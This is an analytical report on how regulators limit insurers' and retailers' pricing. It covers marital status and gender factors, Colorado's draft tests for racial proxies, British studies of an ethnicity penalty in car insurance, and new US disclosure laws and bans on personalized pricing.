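Marital status has been an optional factor since 1996. Insurers typically charge single drivers 5% to 15% more, citing research that they have more collisions, according to NBC Palm Springs' *If you're single auto insurers can legally charge you more* (2026). Consumer Watchdog's *Court Upholds Lara’s Endorsement Of Insurer Discrimination* describes a test that found a larger difference. GEICO quoted a single 50-year-old with a clean record $331.40 for six months, 32% more than the $250.40 it quoted an otherwise identical married driver.

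Unmarried drivers challenged the use of marital status as a rating factor in *Ison v. Lara*, and in July 2026 a state appeals court upheld it two to one. The majority noted that the plaintiffs had not disputed the link between marital status and risk. Presiding Justice Alison Tucher dissented because California's civil rights law has explicitly covered marital status since 2005 and makes no exception for discrimination that actuarial data supports.

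Lara defended the factor in court, but two months after winning he proposed abolishing it. Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026) quotes him saying that rates should reflect driving risk instead of "personal circumstances that have nothing to do with how someone behaves behind the wheel". This is hard to reconcile with his department's position in the lawsuit, since the factor was lawful only because of its relationship to risk.

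A better argument for the proposal is that marriage itself may not make anyone drive more safely. Consumer Watchdog's litigation director, William Pletcher, observed that a widow doesn't become more dangerous when her spouse dies. Insurers can reply that they price the average risk of a group and don't need to know what causes it. Charging married and single drivers the same price would make married drivers subsidize single ones. Farmers and other insurers object to losing this information, and Farmers joined the lawsuit to defend the factor.

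They might recover some of it. Married couples are probably more likely to insure two cars together, so the multi-car discount could grow once an insurer refits its plan without marital status. This will depend partly on whether, and for how long, the state again makes insurers keep their other relativities unchanged.

### Montana's ban and repeal

Montana used the more familiar approach of naming forbidden variables. It required unisex insurance rates from 1985 and was one of six states that already barred gender in car insurance pricing when California did so, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Montana's legislature repealed the requirement in 2021 and also allowed insurers to use marital status. A state judge has since rejected a claim that using marital status violates Montana's constitution (Business Insurance, *For better premiums or worse*, 2026).

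Montana's repeal of its ban was an unusual chance to test how well proxies work. If the permitted variables had already captured most of the information in sex, insurers would have gained little accuracy by using it again, and quotes for otherwise identical men and women would have stayed close together. Large new differences would suggest that proxies had not replaced it. Good evidence on premiums is hard to find for either the ban or its repeal, so Montana's experience doesn't settle the question.

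The two states' rules also differ in who can change them. Montana needed its legislature to restore sex as a rating factor. In California, the commissioner can remove an optional factor by regulation, even one that predicts claims, because under Proposition 103 the commissioner "may" adopt such factors but is not required to. A later commissioner who found that gender had a substantial relationship to risk could presumably restore it.

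### What a closed list costs

California's rules make premiums less accurate. In the tempering example, drivers in high-claim areas pay 90 less than they cost the insurer and those in low-claim areas pay 90 more, so the insurer would rather sell to drivers in low-claim areas. Proposition 103 limits its ability to refuse the others, because anyone who meets the state's definition of a good driver can buy a discounted policy from any insurer. Doug Heller of the Consumer Federation of America testified in 2019 that 90% of drivers qualify. But an insurer can still choose where to advertise and which groups to offer discounts.

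A closed list also delays the use of new kinds of data, including data that would serve the state's own aims. Telematics measures how someone drives far more directly than marital status does. Yet Proposition 103 never defined "driving safety record", as the findings in the California Legislature's *AB311* state, so an insurer can't assume the term covers telematics data. Under the European ban, an insurer could use such data without waiting for anyone to add them to a list.

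Self-driving technology raises the same problem. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, the insurance department considers it already unlawful to charge people more for choosing not to use autonomous driving systems, because the list has no such factor. If these systems prevent accidents, their users will eventually benefit through better driving records, but insurers can't charge them less before then.

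The delay also makes the list useful against proxies, which work best when an insurer can combine many of them. California limits the number of variables and, for some of them, the number of categories. For example, insurers may divide the state into at most 20 bands for claim frequency and 20 for severity, which rules out divisions as fine as the birthdate segments in Allstate's Maryland plan.

Insurers say that shorter lists also hurt competition. Maggie Seidel of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association told Pew that eliminating factors "cuts back on choices that consumers and insurers may want". That is plausible for an insurer whose main advantage is a better pricing model, but Seidel did not estimate how many insurers would sell less or leave. California's record would be hard to use for such an estimate, because Proposition 103 also required insurers to get approval for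 their overall rates. An insurer that stops selling car insurance there may be objecting to the limits on its overall rates, regardless of which rating factors it can use.

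## Testing insurers' models for racial proxies: Colorado and Britain

California decides which variables car insurers may use, whereas Colorado wants to test how insurers' models affect people of different races. A Colorado insurer may use credit scores, shopping habits and other outside data as long as the results don't discriminate unfairly. Testing could catch a proxy that no regulator had thought to ban, but someone has to infer the race of customers who were never asked about it and decide how large a price difference is acceptable.

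Race has long been off limits as a rating factor in much of insurance, so the dispute is about whether other data act as proxies for it. Britain has no official test like Colorado's, but a charity, journalists and the FCA have all measured whether car insurance costs more in areas with more ethnic minority residents.

### A law without a test

Colorado's governor signed the law on July 6, 2021. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* prohibits unfair discrimination by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics in marketing, pricing, claims handling and other insurance practices. It is aimed mainly at "external consumer data", such as credit scores, purchasing habits, education and court records. Using such data is unfair discrimination if three things are true:

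1. The data correlate with a protected characteristic.
2. Using them leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group concerned.
3. That outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation" to the insurance practice, including losses and underwriting costs.

Like the older American test, the third condition lets costs justify a difference. But nobody can check a "reasonable correlation" without a number, so the law required the insurance commissioner to write testing rules. According to Carlton Fields' notes on the first public meeting, the law made insurers responsible for policing themselves because the state's insurance division lacked the resources and expertise to police them.

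The Colorado Division of Insurance began with a governance regulation for life insurers in November 2023 and extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025. Its *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires board oversight, an inventory of data and models, and continuous monitoring. Each insurer also files an annual report of at most ten pages, in which an officer attests that the insurer has complied. The regulation covers only race, although the law lists many other characteristics. *Protecting consumers* (2024), an article by the actuarial consultancy Milliman, explains that the division concentrated on race because insurers can use a statistical method to infer it from data they already have.

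The regulation requires an insurer to correct unfair discrimination "if detected through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division". Five years after the law passed, the division has not established any, although insurers must document how they would deal with discrimination. The division published a draft test for life insurance in September 2023, and the life insurers' trade body responded with its own version in June 2024, according to Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2025), in *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* summarizes a notice, reissued on June 10, 2026, that excuses life, car and health insurers from describing such tests in their annual reports until the testing rules exist.

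Work on a test for car insurance has started. In January 2026, the division told legislators that selected car insurers had supplied detailed pricing data and that the industry had proposed its own testing framework (Colorado Department of Regulatory Agencies, *Department of Regulatory Agencies SMART Act Hearing*, 2026).

### How the draft test works

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, the 2023 draft, applies to life insurers that use external data to decide whom to insure and at what price. It has five steps:

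1. The insurer estimates whether each applicant is Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or White.
2. It uses regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several variables, to compare each group's approvals and premiums with those of White applicants.
3. It checks whether any difference is statistically significant, which the draft defines as a p-value below 0.05.
4. If so, it checks the size of the difference. Testing stops if the gap is below 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% for premiums.
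5. If the gap is larger, the insurer looks for the variable responsible and has to correct the problem.

For premiums, the regression in the second step is

premium per $1,000 of cover = a + b₁ × Hispanic + b₂ × Black + b₃ × Asian or Pacific Islander + controls + error

Each group variable is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, so b₂ is the average difference between Black and White customers after adjusting for the controls. An insurer may control for the type of policy, the amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.

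The size threshold keeps a very large insurer from having to investigate a gap of a fraction of a percent. But a small insurer can pass at the third step despite a large gap. If it approved 80% of 50 Black applicants and 88% of several thousand White ones, the 8-point difference would not be statistically significant, and testing would end there.

### Inferring race from a name and an address

The draft requires the use of Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) to estimate an applicant's race. The method starts with the racial makeup of people who share the applicant's surname, then adjusts for first name and neighbourhood using census data and lists of names.

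For example, consider only two groups and suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White. The applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people, and a Black person is three times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are then

(0.40 / 0.60) × 2 × 3 = 4

which means a probability of 80%. One in five such applicants is White.

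Milliman calls the method "fairly accurate, but certainly not perfect" and notes that names and addresses can't reliably identify some people's race even in theory. The draft sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require insurers to adjust for errors. It also leaves unclear whether insurers should use the probabilities directly or assign each person to the most likely group.

Random mistakes in labeling applicants' race make a gap look smaller. Suppose an insurer approves 90% of White applicants and 84% of Black ones, a gap of 6 points. If 80% of the people it labels Black are Black, and 95% of those it labels White are White, the measured approval rates are 89.7% for White applicants and 85.2% for Black ones. The gap appears to be 4.5 points, so the insurer passes the test.

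### How the choice of controls changes the verdict

The draft covers life insurance, but the effect of controls is easier to see in car insurance, where an address directly affects the price. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of Black and White customers, and 60% of the Black customers and 20% of the White customers live in the city. The insurer charges 1,200 in the city, where each customer costs it 1,000, and 800 in the suburbs, where each customer costs it 800.

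Black customers then pay 1,040 on average and White customers 880. Black customers also cost more on average, 920 against 840.

| What the comparison allows for | Remaining gap | Share of White customers' average premium | Result at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 160 | 18% | Search for the variable |
| Cost, subtracted from each premium | 80 | 9% | Search for the variable |
| Area | 0 | 0% | Stop |

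The insurer passes the test if it controls for area, because everyone in the same area pays the same price. But area is the suspected proxy, so controlling for it removes the effect the test is supposed to find. With no controls, the measured gap includes a difference in costs that the Colorado law lets the insurer charge for. Subtracting costs from prices comes closest to the law's definition, and it leaves a gap of 80 because the insurer charges city customers 200 more than they cost.

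Even controlling for cost can hide this. If the insurer adds cost to the regression as a variable, the gap vanishes, because customers who cost 200 more pay 400 more and the regression attributes all 400 to cost. The gap also vanishes if the insurer overestimates its city costs at 1,200 and subtracts that figure.

Inferring race from addresses can instead overstate the gap. In the extreme case, an insurer that knew only customers' areas would label all city customers Black and everyone else White, and would measure a gap of 400 instead of 160.

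The draft's controls for life insurance avoid the most obvious proxies, but they also leave out medical history, which life insurers have good reason to use. A difference in health between groups could therefore trigger the search for a responsible variable. The premium threshold is also odd because, read literally, it compares a group's premium with the average for all policies, including the group's own. In the example, this shrinks the uncontrolled gap from 18% to 8%, and the larger a group is, the more its own premiums raise the average.

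### Finding the variable responsible

An insurer that exceeds a threshold must run two more regressions. Both include all of its underwriting variables, and the second adds estimated race. If this changes the coefficient of any external variable, that variable counts as unfairly discriminatory under the draft.

The idea is sound when the regression predicts claims. In the earlier example of engine power and sex, adding sex to a model of claims would reduce the coefficient for engine power from 360, the whole difference in cost, to 200, the car's own effect.

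But the draft tells insurers to use premiums. An insurer that refitted its prices without sex charges exactly 360 more for a powerful car, whoever drives it, so the coefficient is 360 whether or not the regression includes sex. Similarly, insurers calculate premiums with a formula that doesn't include race, so a regression that reproduces the formula leaves no variation in premiums for race to explain.

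Real premiums seldom fit a simple regression perfectly, so adding race would usually shift some coefficients a little. The draft sets no minimum size for this shift. An insurer might therefore have to remove a harmless variable while a strong proxy passed the test.

Using claims would fix the main flaw but create practical problems. Life insurers may wait decades for enough deaths to check a new model. Car insurers get claims much sooner, but the American Academy of Actuaries' *Feedback on the Template and Requested Data for the Colorado Data Call* (2025) warns that matching them to premiums is harder than it sounds. For instance, if a data request covers the period up to July 31, a six-month policy sold on July 1 will still cover accidents after that date. The Academy still said that nobody can identify unfair discrimination from premiums without looking at losses.

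Brian Bayerle of the American Council of Life Insurers raised a broader objection, calling Colorado's approach "extremely prescriptive" and unworkable, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*. The search for the responsible variable deserves that criticism. But letting each insurer set its own controls for the test would be worse, since almost any insurer could choose controls that made its gap disappear.

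### The "ethnicity penalty" in British car insurance

Citizens Advice reported in March 2022 that people of colour in England were paying a £280 "ethnicity penalty" for car insurance. It estimated that 26% of them lived in the affected areas, compared with 2% of white people. Among 18,000 people who came to the charity for help with debt, people of colour reported spending £250 a year more on car insurance than white people. They still spent more after Citizens Advice controlled for gender, age and income.

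James Dalton of the Association of British Insurers replied that insurers "never use ethnicity as a factor when setting prices" and that prices reflect individual risk, Insurance Times reported. Insurers that don't use ethnicity could still use proxies for it. Dalton's claim about risk is stronger, because Citizens Advice had no data on claims. It had described its research as exploratory and unable to identify the cause.

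Two later studies kept the driver the same and varied the address. Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* reports that BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, collected quotes for 6,000 addresses and found prices a third higher in some of the English areas with the largest ethnic minority populations. BBC Verify also took crime and road accidents into account. University of Bristol researchers obtained more than 1,000 quotes for a 40-year-old woman with a five-year-old hatchback. Local crime, collisions and the age of the population all affected her price, but *Driving Change* (2025) reports that an extra 15% to 20% in more deprived areas remained unexplained. This result concerns deprivation, so it supports a claim about ethnicity only to the extent that more deprived areas also have larger ethnic minority populations.

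These studies show how much an address can add to a price, but not whether the insurer's costs rise by as much. Only someone with claims data could answer that.

### What the FCA found

The FCA already had the data from its evaluation of the ban on price walking. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales* (Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) uses about 6 million policies from that data to compare small areas of 1,000 to 3,000 residents. Insurers don't record policyholders' ethnicity, so the FCA researchers used the share of each area's residents from ethnic minorities as a stand-in.

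Average premiums rose with that share, but so did insurers' expected claims costs. Most of the difference disappeared when Barakov and colleagues controlled for expected claims, the driver's age, whether the area was urban, how long the customer had stayed, whether the policy renewed automatically, and the combination of insurer and policy type. In Luton, a town north of London with one of the largest remaining differences, the difference fell from almost £300 to £28 on a premium of £627.

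This is much better evidence than the survey of people in debt, and it makes it unlikely that insurers are charging minority areas hundreds of pounds more than their expected costs justify. But £28 is 4.5% of the premium, which is only just below Colorado's threshold, even though people from ethnic minorities make up only 43% of Luton's population. If the £28 is a comparison with an area that has no minority residents, the model implies a difference of about 11% between an entirely minority area and an entirely white one. Hardly any areas are close to entirely minority, and the model can't show whether neighbours of different ethnicity pay different prices.

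The controls may also hide some differences in margin. Barakov and colleagues included expected claims as a variable in the regression, so if insurers took proportionally larger margins from costlier drivers, the regression would attribute those margins to expected claims, as in the example above. Controlling for the insurer has a similar effect. If a company with high prices for a given risk sold mostly in minority areas, the comparison would exclude its extra margin.

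Expected claims are also the insurers' own estimates, so the FCA's researchers checked actual claims and found that these generally rose with the minority share too. That makes it hard to argue that insurers simply invented the extra risk. But the check is rough because the insurers' data on actual claims were less complete. According to Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, in *Annexes for Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England*, expected claims averaged £329 per policy, while recorded costs averaged only £210. The sample also underrepresented minority areas. Based on the populations of the areas where policyholders lived, an estimated 12.4% of them came from ethnic minorities, compared with 18.3% of people in the census.

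Barakov and colleagues suggest that operating costs, uncertainty about risk, or missing local factors could explain the remaining gap. They did not have the insurers' algorithms, so they could not test these explanations or rule out a proxy.

### When is a variable a proxy?

Many actuaries would say that insurers don't discriminate unfairly if their estimates are perfectly accurate and each area's premiums match its claims. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz disagree. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), they define proxy discrimination as using a neutral variable whose predictive value comes at least partly from its correlation with a protected characteristic. Under this definition, an insurer can discriminate by proxy without intending to.

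If the two groups in the engine power example were racial groups instead of men and women, an actuary would still consider 360 the correct price difference for a powerful car because it matches the claims. Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, 160 of that difference would be proxy discrimination, even though the car is also a cause of claims.

The national council of American state legislators who specialize in insurance adopted a much narrower definition in 2021. It covers only the intentional substitution of a neutral factor for race or a similar characteristic. Under that definition, the insurer in the example has done nothing wrong unless it chose engine power in order to discriminate. This would make almost any automated model lawful, because a model can use a proxy without anyone intending it to.

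The actuaries' best argument is that removing proxy effects makes some drivers subsidize others. If the insurer charged only for the car's own effect, using the fixed weights described earlier, drivers of powerful cars would pay 120 less than they cost the insurer and everyone else would pay 40 more. But anyone who accepts a ban on pricing by race has already accepted this kind of subsidy, because a ban makes a difference only if insurers would otherwise find race useful. It's hard to see why a subsidy that is acceptable when the insurer deletes race from its model should become unacceptable when it also deletes the effect of race on the other variables.

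Race doesn't cause car accidents, so if it predicts claims, it must do so through other factors, such as road conditions or long commutes. Some of what looks like a proxy for race may therefore be a proxy for those unmeasured risks, which an insurer could legitimately charge for if it had the data. But some accepted variables also carry information about race. Milliman lists traffic violations among the factors that car insurers regard as traditional, yet a driver's record depends partly on how often the police stop that driver.

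Colorado hasn't clearly chosen a side. Its law appears to allow the full 360, since the difference is proportional to losses. An external variable would fail the draft test if adding race changed its coefficient at all, which is closer to Prince and Schwarcz's definition. Colorado will have to settle this in a final testing rule, even if the rule is written as a technical document about regression.

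### Rules about governance

Most American regulators have avoided the question by regulating insurers' processes. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI that states can issue as their own. The bulletin states that existing law applies to decisions made with AI and that insurers should have a written programme for governing its use, including checks for errors and bias. The NAIC has since developed an evaluation tool, a set of questionnaires that examiners can use to find out where an insurer uses AI, how it manages the risks, and which data its high-risk systems rely on.

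Texas issued similar guidance in a 2026 bulletin, separate from its notice on price optimization. It expects insurers to test their AI systems, have people review consequential decisions and produce records on request, according to ResourcePro's *Texas TDI Issues New AI Bulletin*. The bulletin also covers outside vendors. In December 2026 Connecticut proposed requiring ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and requiring insurers to be able to halt unauthorized AI actions, according to Rodriguez (2026), *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*.

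An inventory of models would have helped the officials in Nevada and West Virginia who didn't know that Allstate was using retention models in their states. But a duty to test for bias does little to constrain insurers unless the regulator specifies the test. The insurer in the city and suburbs example could control for area, truthfully report that it found no racial gap, and keep charging city customers 200 more than they cost.

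### Have any of these rules changed prices?

There is no good evidence that Colorado's law has changed insurers' rates. Until July 2025, the law required the state's insurance division to tell legislators each year about any rate changes that resulted from it. The division's January 2025 slides, in *Department of Regulatory Agencies SMART Act Hearing* (2025), describe its meetings and the reports it had received from insurers but mention no rate changes. Its January 2026 slides don't mention any either.

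An insurer could still have dropped a risky variable in advance, and the division might not have known why. Outsiders would have trouble finding out, because Colorado's law makes insurers' submissions under it, including test results, confidential. Reporters could reconstruct Allstate's Maryland plan only because that filing was public. The commissioner may publish combined or anonymized data, which would be enough to show whether racial gaps in premiums were shrinking, but insurers would first need a common way to measure those gaps.

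## Laws on personalized pricing outside insurance

Personalized pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, means using a person's data to decide what price to offer them. Supermarkets, airlines, hotels and delivery apps can, like insurers, use customer data to predict who will accept a higher price. American insurers generally have to show a regulator what they expect their customers to cost, but these other businesses don't.

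The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, began studying personalized pricing in July 2024. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, said that charging people different prices based on their data was "ancient and commonplace" in industries such as insurance and credit, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Announces Inquiry into Surveillance Pricing*.

Rental housing has raised a different problem, algorithmic price-fixing. If competing landlords all follow the same pricing software, it may coordinate their rents and keep them high, even if every tenant pays the same. Personalized pricing needs only one seller that charges its customers different amounts. A law against one practice can therefore fail to cover the other.

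### What sellers can do with the data

The FTC's first results (2025) drew on documents from six companies that supply pricing software or advice, including Mastercard and the consultancy McKinsey. The companies together had at least 250 clients, including grocery stores, clothing retailers, car rental companies and online casinos. Their tools could use a customer's location and past purchases, as well as how far the customer scrolled down a page or how much of a video they watched. Some tools set prices for a whole store, while others estimated an individual's price sensitivity and produced a personal price or discount.

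FTC staff gave the example of a pharmacy that sends discount codes to occasional buyers of a product but not to regular ones, who would probably buy it anyway. An insurer with a retention model makes much the same calculation. In another example, a shop infers that a customer is a new parent and puts expensive baby thermometers on the first page of search results. New parents would tend to spend more even if each thermometer cost everyone the same.

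These examples were hypothetical. Ferguson (2025) objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the FTC was publishing early impressions instead of robust findings. He had a point, because the examples show what the tools could do but not how many people pay more as a result. The FTC had still not released a full report by August 2026, according to TechSpot's *FTC warns companies over AI-powered personalized pricing*.

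In October the FTC (2026), by then chaired by Ferguson, announced a second inquiry. It ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and major airlines, to explain how they use personal data to set prices. This inquiry could produce better evidence than the first because sellers know what their customers paid.

The known cases are scattered. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by California prosecutors, who said it showed customers higher prices in the store than in the parking lot. Customers already in the store have less reason to shop elsewhere. In 2025 a San Francisco news outlet found that the same New York hotel rooms cost less when its reporter's browser appeared to be in Phoenix or the Midwest. New York City's council cited a whistleblower who said that a ride-hailing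 app charged people more when their phone batteries were low.

### The Instacart tests

The best measurements come from tests of Instacart, a grocery delivery platform, in September 2025. The think tank Groundwork Collaborative worked with Consumer Reports and the news organization More Perfect Union to recruit 437 volunteers for five tests, each at a different Safeway or Target store (Groundwork Collaborative, *Same Cart Different Price*, 2025). In each test, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items into their online carts at the same time and sent in screenshots. The researchers removed incomplete or incorrect submissions and analysed the remaining 193.

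About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At a Seattle Safeway, a box of crackers cost $3.99 for 8% of shoppers and $4.89 for 62%. Whole baskets varied less, by about 7%, partly because a shopper who saw high prices for most items could see low ones for others.

Groundwork Collaborative calculated that this variation could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, which is 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a household spends on groceries. But 7% is the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets, so a household would pay $1,200 more only if it always got the highest prices instead of the lowest. If Instacart assigned prices at random each time, the high and low prices a household got would partly cancel out.

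Instacart said that it did assign them at random. It told the researchers that the experiments used no personal or demographic data, that most customers saw the standard price, and that only ten retail partners took part. It also said that retailers controlled their own prices. Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart and didn't dictate prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

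The data fit the claim of random assignment. Shoppers fell into groups with identical prices, and the researchers found no meaningful link between prices and age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart. But the five tests averaged about 39 people each (193 in total), too few to rule out a small effect. The researchers also had no record of what the volunteers had browsed, and they collected shopping histories only in the Target tests.

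Random prices are still useful for price optimization because they let a seller measure price elasticity. According to Fortune (2025), the program was meant to help retailers learn what prices customers would pay. A retailer can use this information to choose a single, more profitable price for everybody, without any personal data. Instacart advertised that its pricing software could raise a grocer's sales by 1% to 3% and the profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%.

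Instacart ended the tests on December 22, 2025, less than a month after the report came out. It promised that two families shopping for the same items, at the same time and from the same store, would see the same prices. Retailers may still charge different prices at different stores, and the company still offers promotions and discounts. Instacart had told the researchers that makers of packaged goods might use behavioural data to decide who gets those discounts, so customers can still pay different amounts.

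### New York's notice

New York was the first state to require sellers to tell customers about personalized pricing. Its law took effect on November 10, 2025. A seller whose algorithm uses a customer's personal data to set a price must display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" near the price. This is a rule on process, so a seller that displays the notice can charge any price.

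The text in New York State Senate's *Section 349-A Pricing* (2025) defines personal data broadly, as anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device. It makes exceptions for:

- companies subject to insurance law, and many financial firms
- ride fares that use location only to calculate the trip's distance and duration
- prices for existing subscribers that are lower than the price in their subscription contract

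Because of the first exception, a store that gives a shopper a personal discount on shampoo must show the notice, but an insurer that uses a retention model to set a driver's price need not. New York's insurance regulator had warned that such insurance pricing might be illegal, but the warning doesn't help customers find out whether their insurer uses it.

The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued in July 2025 to block the law. It argued that the notice violated retailers' freedom of speech and that algorithmic pricing saved customers money, according to Law360's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025). Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October because the federation had not plausibly shown a violation, Stempel reported for Reuters. The federation appealed, and both sides filed briefs in early 2026.

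Some companies complied by displaying the notice. Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* says customers have seen it in food delivery apps. In January 2026 the state's attorney general asked Instacart about "substantial price variations among shoppers", according to PYMNTS. She must send a company a letter and give it time to fix the problem before asking a court for a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, so a company that omits the notice risks little until it receives her letter.

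The larger weakness is that customers learn almost nothing from the notice. In the two-customer example, the shopper offered 580 and the loyal customer offered 850 would read the same sentence. Neither would know which data the seller used, or whether the data raised or lowered the price. Groundwork Collaborative makes this criticism and says it's also unclear what a customer could do in response. A more useful notice would show the public price next to the personal one, so the loyal customer could see the difference and leave.

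The FTC has proposed something closer to that. Under its draft policy of August 19, 2026, if customers reasonably expect their data not to affect a price, the seller should disclose that it personalized the price and explain the basis for doing so, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States* (2026). The agency would treat some failures to do this as deceptive or unfair. Willkie (2026) lists the agency's examples, including a hotel that raises its rate for someone attending a funeral and a ride-hailing company that charges more when a customer has no competing app. The FTC concedes in the draft that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances, according to InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone*.

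### The bans and their exceptions

Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and Seattle have gone further than requiring disclosure and banned some forms of personalized pricing. New York State's legislature passed a ban in June 2026, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November. New York City's council approved its own ban in November 2026 by 44 votes to 5.

| Measure | Status | Kind of rule | Main exceptions |
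|---|---|---|---|
| New York State's disclosure law | In force since November 2025 | Process | Insurers, many financial firms, some ride fares, some subscriber prices |
| FTC's draft policy | Proposed in August 2026 | Mainly process | Prices that customers expect to depend on their data |
| New Jersey's ban | Signed in July 2026 | Inputs | Goods other than groceries |
| New York State's ban | Passed in June 2026, unsigned in mid-November | Inputs, with process rules for discounts | Insurers, some lenders, loyalty schemes, discounts based on purchase history |
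| New York City's ban | Approved by the council in November 2026 | Inputs | Loyalty schemes, discounts for groups such as veterans and students |

None of these measures restricts what a seller may optimize for. A shop may still use a demand model to find the most profitable price to charge everyone. Florida's definition of price optimization would have covered the same practice by an insurer.

New Jersey's law covers personal data that shops collect online or through sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). The law also bars shops from installing new electronic shelf labels for a year, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). These labels let a shop change prices within minutes, but everyone in the aisle sees the same price. New York's legislators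 did not restrict the labels, according to Campbell's *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026).

Industry opposition has stopped or narrowed other bills. Colorado legislators withdrew a proposed ban in 2025 after companies objected. A California bill would originally have banned using personal information to set prices, but the state senate's appropriations committee narrowed it to grocery stores that use the information to raise prices. Its sponsor then postponed it to 2026. In August 2026 a California lawmaker was making a last push for a ban before the session ended, according to CBS News' *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline*.

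The New York State bill shows how hard it is to separate a personalized price from a discount. An amended Senate version, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would bar sellers from using an algorithm and personal data to charge customers different prices for a good. It would still allow several kinds of "bona fide custom discount". A seller could give one to every member of a loyalty scheme, to people who say they belong to a broad group such as teachers, or to customers with a certain purchase history at that seller. The seller would have to disclose the conditions in advance and give the discount to anyone who meets them.

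The exception for purchase history could allow much of what the bill otherwise forbids. Suppose the seller in the two-customer example sets a public price of 850 and offers 270 off to anyone who hasn't bought for three months. If only the shopper qualifies, the customers pay 580 and 850, as they would under separate optimized prices. Purchase history would be an imperfect proxy in practice, but it could still recover part of the profit the seller loses by charging a single price.

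The duty to disclose the conditions does limit this strategy, because loyal customers could read the offer and wait three months. They couldn't do that if a hidden model chose who got the discount. The bill also forbids the seller to combine purchase history with other data, so the seller couldn't use browsing or location to improve the prediction.

Unlike American insurance law, this version makes no general exception for differences in cost. Its definition of a price includes any fees a customer must pay to receive the goods. Read literally, the bill could therefore stop a shop from using software to charge more for delivery to a distant address. The bill would let the attorney general write regulations, which could probably fix this.

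A company that broke these rules would face a supplemental penalty of up to $5,000 for the first violation and $20,000 for each later one, or its profit from the violations if that was greater. Tying the penalty to profit improves on the disclosure law, since a large retailer could otherwise treat the fines as a cost of doing business.

### Do personalized prices help people who can't pay much?

Economists' main argument for personalized pricing is that it lets a seller serve people who would not buy at a single high price. Suppose an online course costs the seller 10 per customer. One hundred customers would pay up to 30, and another group would pay up to 16. Whether personalized prices bring in new customers depends on the size of the second group:

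| | 100 price-sensitive customers | 300 price-sensitive customers |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable single price | 30 | 16 |
| Customers who buy at the single price | 100 | 400 |
| Personalized prices | 30 and 16 | 30 and 16 |
| Customers who buy at personalized prices | 200 | 400 |
| Extra profit from personalizing | 600 | 1,400 |

In the first case, 100 more people take the course and nobody pays more. In the second, everyone was already buying, so the seller just charges the 100 customers who can pay more an extra 14 each. A ban would do harm in the first case and protect customers in the second.

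Even in the first case, the new customers gain almost nothing if the seller knows exactly the most they would pay, because it charges them that amount. They benefit more if the seller's estimates are poor or a competitor undercuts its price. Better data could therefore help a seller sell to more people who are price-sensitive while leaving each with less of the benefit.

The two-customer example from insurance is closer to the second case. Separate prices lower the loyal customer's chance of buying by as much as they raise the shopper's, so expected sales don't rise. Economists measure customers' benefit as the most they would pay minus what they do pay. By that measure, the two customers together lose about 78 under separate prices, while the insurer gains 52.

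Price-sensitive people are also not necessarily poor. The hotel prices fit the economists' argument if people browsing from San Francisco are richer on average than those in Phoenix. The Target case doesn't fit it, because customers apparently paid more because they had already made the trip. A tired parent or someone with a dying phone may accept a high price because they are in a hurry, whatever their income.

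Little direct evidence exists on the overall effect. Suppliers told the FTC that their tools raised revenue by 2% to 5% and margins by 1% to 4%. Higher margins are hard to reconcile with the idea that personalization mainly gives people discounts. But the tools may also have cut costs, and suppliers have a reason to exaggerate. Data on the British ban on charging loyal customers more are better, but they don't settle whether poorer customers gained or lost.

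### Enforcement without a cost benchmark

A regulator can compare an insurance premium with the expected cost that the insurer has documented, but no such figure exists for most other prices. Groundwork Collaborative notes that a 2022 FTC policy statement cited legislative history describing "price discrimination not justified by differences in cost or distribution" as potentially unfair. This resembles the American insurance test, but a shop doesn't have to file its costs, and some costs are hard to define. For instance, an airline spends very little extra to fill an empty seat, so a fare based on that cost would not pay for the plane.

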